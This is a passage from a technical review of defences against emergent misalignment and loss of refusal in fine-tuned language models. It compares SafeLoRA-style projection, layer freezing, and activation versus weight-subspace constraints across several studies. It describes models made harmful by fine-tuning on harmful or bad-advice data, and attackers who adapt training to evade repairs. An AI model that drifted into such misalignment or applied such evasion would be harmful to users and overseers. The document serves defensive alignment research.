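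The study's biggest gap on the question of constraining weights is that it tests neither an L2 penalty toward the initial weights nor layer freezing. Every run used weight decay, which pulls the LoRA factors toward zero, but far too weakly to count as a test of distance penalties. With a coefficient of 0.01, a learning rate of 0.0001 and about 340 steps, it would shrink a factor by less than 0.04% over the whole run.

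### Other comparisons from 2026

No other comparison from 2026 appears to test a weight constraint against emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues cite the original SafeLoRA paper among defences that reduce emergent misalignment without removing it, but the SafeLoRA paper tested only loss of refusal.

Constraints on activations have worked somewhat better. Drake and Eberstadt describe concept-ablation fine-tuning, a 2025 method by Helena Casademunt and colleagues, as the method closest to their own defence. It finds directions in the activations that correspond to unwanted concepts and projects them out during training, but not when the model is used afterwards. This reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Unlike LDIFS, the method acts on a few chosen directions, and unlike SafeLoRA,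 it lets the model learn the task in some other way.

*PRISM* (2026) compares an L2 penalty toward the initial weights, elastic weight consolidation and layer freezing in Llama-3.1-8B, but it measures forgetting rather than emergent misalignment. The two penalties did only slightly better than replay, which resembles interleaving because it mixes old data into the training. *PRISM* explains this by arguing that constraining weights constrains the model's internal features only indirectly. Emergent misalignment might respond differently, but the result gives no reason to expect a distance penalty to beat interleaving by much.

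An unplanned result in the benchmark of Domingues and colleagues is closer to a test of freezing. They trained LoRA adapters on eight models and thirteen datasets, and one model, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly became more misaligned on any dataset. Its average misalignment rate went from 13.5% to 13.7%, even though the adapters had trained successfully and were active during the tests. They suggest that the model's unusual design may be responsible. Only 16 of its 64 layers use ordinary attention to carry information between parts of a text. The other 48 use a different mechanism, which the adapters left frozen.

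If that explanation is right, freezing the parts that carry information through the text could prevent emergent misalignment even with much of every layer still trainable. But Qwen3.8-27B could also be resistant for other reasons, such as its earlier safety training. Gemma-4-31B, the other recent model in the benchmark, was the second most resistant. Training Qwen3.8-27B again with adapters on the frozen mechanism would show which explanation is correct. If misalignment then appeared, the next experiment would be to freeze the corresponding parts of a model known to become misaligned.

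## Whether safety occupies a separable part of weight space

Projection methods assume that some directions in weight space carry a model's safe behaviour, and that a provider can protect these directions without blocking what the model learns from the customer's data. This requires two separate conditions to hold. Harmful changes have to lie in directions that the provider can find in advance, and useful changes have to lie mostly in other directions. If only the first condition holds, projection can still make a model safer, but it will remove useful learning along with the harm.

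Existing methods differ in which directions they keep. SafeLoRA keeps changes that lie in the directions of the alignment matrix V, while GuardSpace does almost the opposite and avoids the directions that the initial model uses to process harmful requests. Both reduced loss of refusal in their developers' tests, so a successful defence is poor evidence for the theory behind it. Almost any projection also makes an update smaller, and a smaller update usually does less harm. A better test compares the supposedly safe directions with random ones and measures useful learning as well as harm.

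### Alignment directions against random directions

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, ran this test on two Llama and three Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they used singular value decomposition to rank the output directions of V by strength, and collected the k strongest as the columns of a matrix U. They then split each fine-tuning update into two parts,

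ΔW = UUᵀΔW + (I − UUᵀ)ΔW,

where I is the identity matrix. UUᵀΔW lies in V's strongest directions, and the remainder lies outside them. Adding only one part to the aligned model shows what that part does. Unlike SafeLoRA's approximation, this projection does not rescale what it keeps. As controls, the researchers built the same projection from randomly chosen singular directions of V and from a random matrix.

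They fine-tuned all the weights of each aligned model, once on 20,000 maths problems and once on 4,000 harmful questions with harmful answers. The table shows the results of keeping half of the directions, taken either from the top of V's ranking or from a random matrix. Harmfulness is GPT-4o-mini's average rating, from 1 to 5, of replies to harmful requests.

| Model | Maths accuracy, before → after | V's strongest half | Random half | Harmfulness, before → after | V's strongest half | Random half |
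|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 13 → 36% | 25% | 22% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| Llama-2 7B | 20 → 30% | 26% | 25% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.15 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47 → 61% | 55% | 53% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.74 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61 → 72% | 65% | 64% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74 → 81% | 76% | 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.48 |

In every model, V's strongest half preserved more of both the maths learning and the harm than a random half did. For harmful and maths updates alike, V's directions retained about the same share of the update's squared norm as random ones, and that share grew in proportion to the number of directions kept. The difference was therefore not due to V's strongest half holding a larger part of the update.

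So neither kind of update concentrates in V's strongest directions, but a change of a given size has more effect in those directions. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that alignment training moves the weights along directions to which the model is sensitive in general. Restricting updates to those directions would then control how much the model's behaviour changes, but not whether it improves.

The results for harm and maths are less alike than this conclusion suggests. In Llama-2 7B, V's strongest half kept 52% of the rise in harmfulness and a random half kept 25%, while for maths the figures were 60% and 50%. V's advantage over random directions was also larger for harm than for maths in all three Qwen models. But accuracy and harmfulness are measured on different scales, and the accuracy differences are only one to three points, so this is weak evidence that V's directions have a special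 connection with safety. If they do, that counts against SafeLoRA, because it keeps the directions in which harmful changes have the most effect.

The researchers also tried removing V's strongest directions instead of keeping them. They trained on 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples, so that a single update contained both kinds of learning. If the harm lay in V's directions, removing them should have reduced harmfulness much faster than accuracy, but the two fell together. Removing random directions worked better, because it reduced harmfulness at a similar rate and accuracy more slowly.

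That result is based on the paper's graphs. The accompanying table appears to describe keeping directions, since its caption describes it that way and its scores rise with the fraction. If so, it repeats the earlier pattern on mixed data. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, V's strongest half gave 55% accuracy and a harmfulness score of 1.80, compared with 52% and 1.68 for a random half.

### Overlap between different updates

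Safety might still occupy some other subspace that V's strongest directions don't reveal. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the updates with one another. Let Q₁ hold the k₁ strongest output directions of one update and Q₂ the k₂ strongest of another. Their overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂),

which is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. For the single directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), it is 0.36.

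Alignment training and harmful fine-tuning change safety in opposite ways, so if a safety subspace existed, both should change the weights within it. Yet the alignment and harmful updates never had the largest overlap of any pair in any layer of any model. The maths and harmful updates overlapped most. That could be partly because both started from the same aligned weights and used the same training settings, whereas the alignment update came from the developer's own, much longer training.

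A further comparison partly answers this objection. The researchers did their own safety training on the base models, using the same settings as for the other updates, and found the largest overlap between the maths and safety updates. But this training was weak, lowering the harmfulness score of Llama-2 7B only from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's chat version scores 1.74. A subspace extracted from such a model may therefore capture little that is related to safety.

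These comparisons all concern the directions that account for most of an update, but a behaviour can depend on a direction that accounts for very little. The paper's test on activations has the same problem. The researchers recorded activations for 5,000 maths prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets, and the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the maths prompts. Yet the work on freezing layers showed that a linear classifier, which needs only one direction, can tell harmful from harmless prompts quite well. The evidence therefore shows that the dominant directions are shared, which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. It still undermines a method that takes its safe directions from the strongest part of V.

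### Adding safety without disturbing other abilities

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*. They further trained three chat models for safety on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers, with no ordinary data mixed in. They trained each model once with full fine-tuning and once with a LoRA adapter, usually of rank 8.

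Both methods stopped most jailbreaks, but full fine-tuning had far worse side effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, jailbreaks from one benchmark had succeeded 18.3% of the time. LoRA reduced this to 0.45% and full fine-tuning to 0.05%. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 54.5% to 53.5% with LoRA and to 9.3% with full fine-tuning. The fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless requests, so the low score doesn't mean they had forgotten the answers. LoRA also lowered Mistral-7B's MMLU score by about three points.

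The researchers attribute the difference to which input directions an update responds to. They measured the cosine between each of the safety update's eight strongest input directions and each of the initial weight matrix's eight strongest. The largest cosine was typically under 0.1 for LoRA and generally over 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

A low value means that the update has little effect on the output for the inputs that the initial matrix amplifies most. The toy matrix W₀, with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), amplifies the input (1, 0) most. An update with rows (0, 0.3) and (0, 0.4) leaves the output for that input unchanged, whereas the original toy update, with rows (0.3, 0) and (0.4, 0), changes it.

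Other measurements support this account. In most layers, the LoRA updates were larger than the full fine-tuning updates, yet they moved the activations less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks. LoRA adapters trained on finance and code responded more to the initial matrix's strongest directions than the safety adapter did, and they harmed general abilities more.

A cosine under 0.1 is close to what random directions would give, though. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Comparing eight directions with eight others in each of Llama's 224 attention and feed-forward matrices gives about 14,000 pairs, and the largest cosine among that many random pairs would be about 0.06. The safety adapter therefore overlaps with the model's strongest directions about as little as a random update would. The greater overlap from full fine-tuning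 is the result that needs explaining. The comparison also covers only eight of the thousands of directions in each matrix.

### How both findings can hold

Mou and colleagues compare a safety update with the weights that preceded it, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues compare alignment updates with later updates. Safety training can leave a model's existing abilities intact without occupying a part of weight space that later harmful training has to pass through.

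Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal score is above 1, and a harmful request produces the input (1, 1) and an initial score of 0. A safety adapter responds only to the first number and adds 1.5 to the score, so the model refuses. Later fine-tuning adds an update that responds only to the second number and subtracts 1.5. The score returns to 0 and the model complies, even though the two updates respond to perpendicular directions and the safety adapter is unchanged.

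A defence that protected the adapter's direction would not have blocked the harmful update. Similarly, models in the layer-freezing experiments stopped refusing even though more than half of their layers were intact.

Mou and colleagues' experiments on repeated training don't show whether safety occupies a separable part of weight space, because each new round added more safety data. A direct test would be to fine-tune the safer model on harmful examples, remove the part of the new update that lies in the safety adapter's directions, and check whether refusal returns. Repeating the test with a harmless task would show how much the removal impairs learning that task.

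### Direction or shrinkage

SafeLoRA's projection changes an update's direction and also shrinks it, and either change could restore refusal. Lee and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned the model on harmful examples and applied a version of SafeLoRA that does not shrink the update's component along V's strongest direction. As a control, they scaled the original update to each matrix by a constant so that its norm matched the projected update's.

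After ordinary harmful fine-tuning, projection restored more refusal than shrinkage, although shrinkage alone restored a good part of it. Against attackers who had adapted their training to evade a different repair, shrinkage worked as well as projection, but both restored refusal almost completely, so the comparison could not have revealed an advantage from direction.

Direction mattered in the ordinary case, but this doesn't show that V's directions are the safe ones, because projecting an update usually removes more of its original effect than shrinking it to the same norm does. For example, the update (3, 4) has norm 5. Projecting it onto the first axis gives (3, 0), with norm 3, and shrinking it to norm 3 gives (1.8, 2.4). The projected update moves 1.8 along the original direction, while the shrunken one moves 3.

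An exact projection that keeps a fraction s of an update's norm keeps s² of the movement along the update's original direction, while shrinking the update to the same norm keeps s. At s = 0.1, the projection keeps 1% of that movement and shrinkage keeps 10%. Even a projection onto meaningless directions could therefore beat the shrinkage control.

A fair comparison needs random directions and the same final norm. Lee and colleagues tried a random subspace. It restored much less refusal after ordinary fine-tuning, but it also left several times as much of the update in place. All the training examples in this experiment were harmful, so it could not show whether projection preserves useful learning.

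Another of their experiments did use mixed data. The researchers trained nine adapters on 100 examples each, of which 5 to 35% were harmful. They then removed the strongest singular directions of the update itself, rather than directions from V, and removed only as many as they needed to restore most of the refusals. This took between one and four directions per matrix.

How much of the useful learning survived depends on the measure. The repaired models kept 98% of their improvement in predicting reference answers, but only 28% of their improvement in how closely their own answers matched the references. The harm also became harder to isolate with longer training. When the researchers trained all the main matrices on purely harmful data, removing the top two directions brought refusal back to 85% after one pass of training but only 34% after eight. Harm and useful learning may therefore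 be partly separable in a short fine-tuning run even if there is no fixed safety subspace that a provider could find beforehand.

### Removing a direction from activations and from weights

The experiments above measure loss of refusal. For emergent misalignment, Nadaf tested whether blocking the same set of directions works equally well in activations and in weights. He used the reckless-versus-cautious directions he had extracted from an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

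He then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while keeping these directions out of its activations. At three of the 48 layers, he replaced the activation h at every token with

h − QQᵀh,

where the columns of Q are up to four directions for that layer. He switched this off before testing, so the results reflect what the weights had learned.

Removing these directions reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. The rate also fell from 25.9% to 0.0% in a model trained on reckless sports advice. After a second pass through the financial data, the rate was 0.02%, whereas misalignment had returned by that point with *BLOCK-EM*'s penalty on selected features.

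The intervention also removed the narrow behaviour, cutting the share of in-domain answers that showed the trained bad advice from 90.2% to 0.0%. Nadaf measured this on the same alignment scale as general misalignment, so a model whose answers all become aligned must score zero. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model has lost a specifically misaligned character or can no longer learn any bad character.

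A harmless fine-tuning run kept a perfect score under the same projection, but that score, too, measured alignment rather than learning. Teaching the model something unfamiliar, such as Faroese, would better test whether it can still learn.

The random control also has a weakness. Four random directions out of 5,120 account on average for less than 0.1% of an activation's squared length, while the extracted directions account for more. Some of the effect might therefore come from removing directions the model uses heavily, whatever they represent. Nadaf checked one such possibility. The extracted directions overlap with the direction for the model's usual assistant character, but misalignment still fell to zero when he left that direction intact.

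Blocking the same directions in the weights had no effect. A filter removed the components along the extracted directions from every gradient of B, the LoRA factor that sets an update's output directions. The model gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time with the filter and 26.7% without it, and it learned the bad financial advice about equally well in both cases.

### Why the two operations differ

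A frozen layer's output can change when earlier layers change its input, and for the same reason a direction can appear in the activations without any weight update that points along it. Let u be the blocked direction and suppose that a layer's update satisfies uᵀΔW = 0. If training elsewhere in the model shifts this layer's input from x to x + δ, its output along u changes by

uᵀ(W₀ + ΔW)(x + δ) − uᵀW₀x = uᵀW₀δ,

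which need not be zero.

For example, let the later matrix W₀ have rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 1), and let the blocked direction u be (1, 0). An earlier layer adds 0.8 to the second number in the activation, which the filter allows. W₀ turns this added (0, 0.8) into (0.4, 0.8), which has a component of 0.4 along u. Projecting the activations would remove that component regardless of which layer caused it.

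The two experiments also trained different matrices. Nadaf trained adapters on seven types of matrix in each layer for the activation experiment, but only on the two types that write their results into the residual stream for the weight experiment. Because the experiments differ in more than where the operation was applied, each result is meaningful only when compared with its own control.

The narrower training makes the failure more informative in one respect, because the filter applied to every matrix that could change. Any new movement along the blocked directions therefore had to come from the initial weights' response to other changes. Either the misalignment relied on that movement, or it did not need those directions at all in this version of the training.

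He also ran the reverse filter, which allowed updates only along the extracted directions, at most 12 in total. The model still became misaligned, at a rate of 11.5%, and gave the kind of bad advice it was trained on about half the time. Updates along these directions can therefore cause some of the harm, but training doesn't depend on them.

Editing the weights after training failed for similar reasons. In three published misaligned models, the component along the extracted directions made up only 0.3% of the weight change, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment. Nadaf also removed the directions from a model's weights and then repeated the extraction. About 97% of what he extracted the second time lay inside the subspace he had just removed. He judged these edits using the probabilities the models assigned to prepared answers rather than the answers they wrote.

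Refusal shows a similar gap between activations and weights, since a direction that controls refusal in an undamaged model may not be enough to repair a damaged one. When Lee and colleagues removed a single direction from the activations of undamaged models, refusal fell from 92–99% to 2–6%. But adding that direction back to a damaged Llama model restored refusal only to 37%. In a damaged Qwen model it restored refusal to 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of harmless prompts.

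### A subspace built from the updates themselves

Because activation directions translate so poorly into weight directions, an alternative is to look for the harmful subspace in the weight updates of misaligned models. Nadaf extracted eight directions shared by the updates of the three published models. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice concentrates its changes in the subspace spanned by these directions about a hundred times more than chance would predict. He then repeated the fine-tuning while preventing the weights from changing within that subspace.

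His main measure was a log-probability margin, which is how much more probable a misaligned answer is under the model than an aligned answer of similar length, averaged over questions unrelated to the training data. Blocking the shared subspace lowered the margin by 0.541, compared with 0.149 for a random subspace of the same size. The reduction is borderline significant (p = 0.033 or 0.052, depending on whether related questions are counted separately). In about 700 written answers per model, the misalignment rate fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, which could be noise.

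Blocking the shared subspace also made the model much worse at portraying a bad character on request, which a customer might want for fiction. On a separate margin for such portrayals, the model scored 9.31 after ordinary fine-tuning, 3.50 with the shared subspace blocked, and 9.56 with the random subspace blocked. These weight directions are therefore related to bad characters, but blocking them weakened the legitimate ability far more clearly than it reduced emergent misalignment.

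These results come from one author, who tested one model and one constraint strength. He did not measure how closely this weight subspace corresponds to the activation directions that prevented misalignment so completely. As with *BLOCK-EM*, a provider would first have to train misaligned models, and the constraint would then protect only against customer data that causes harm through the same directions.
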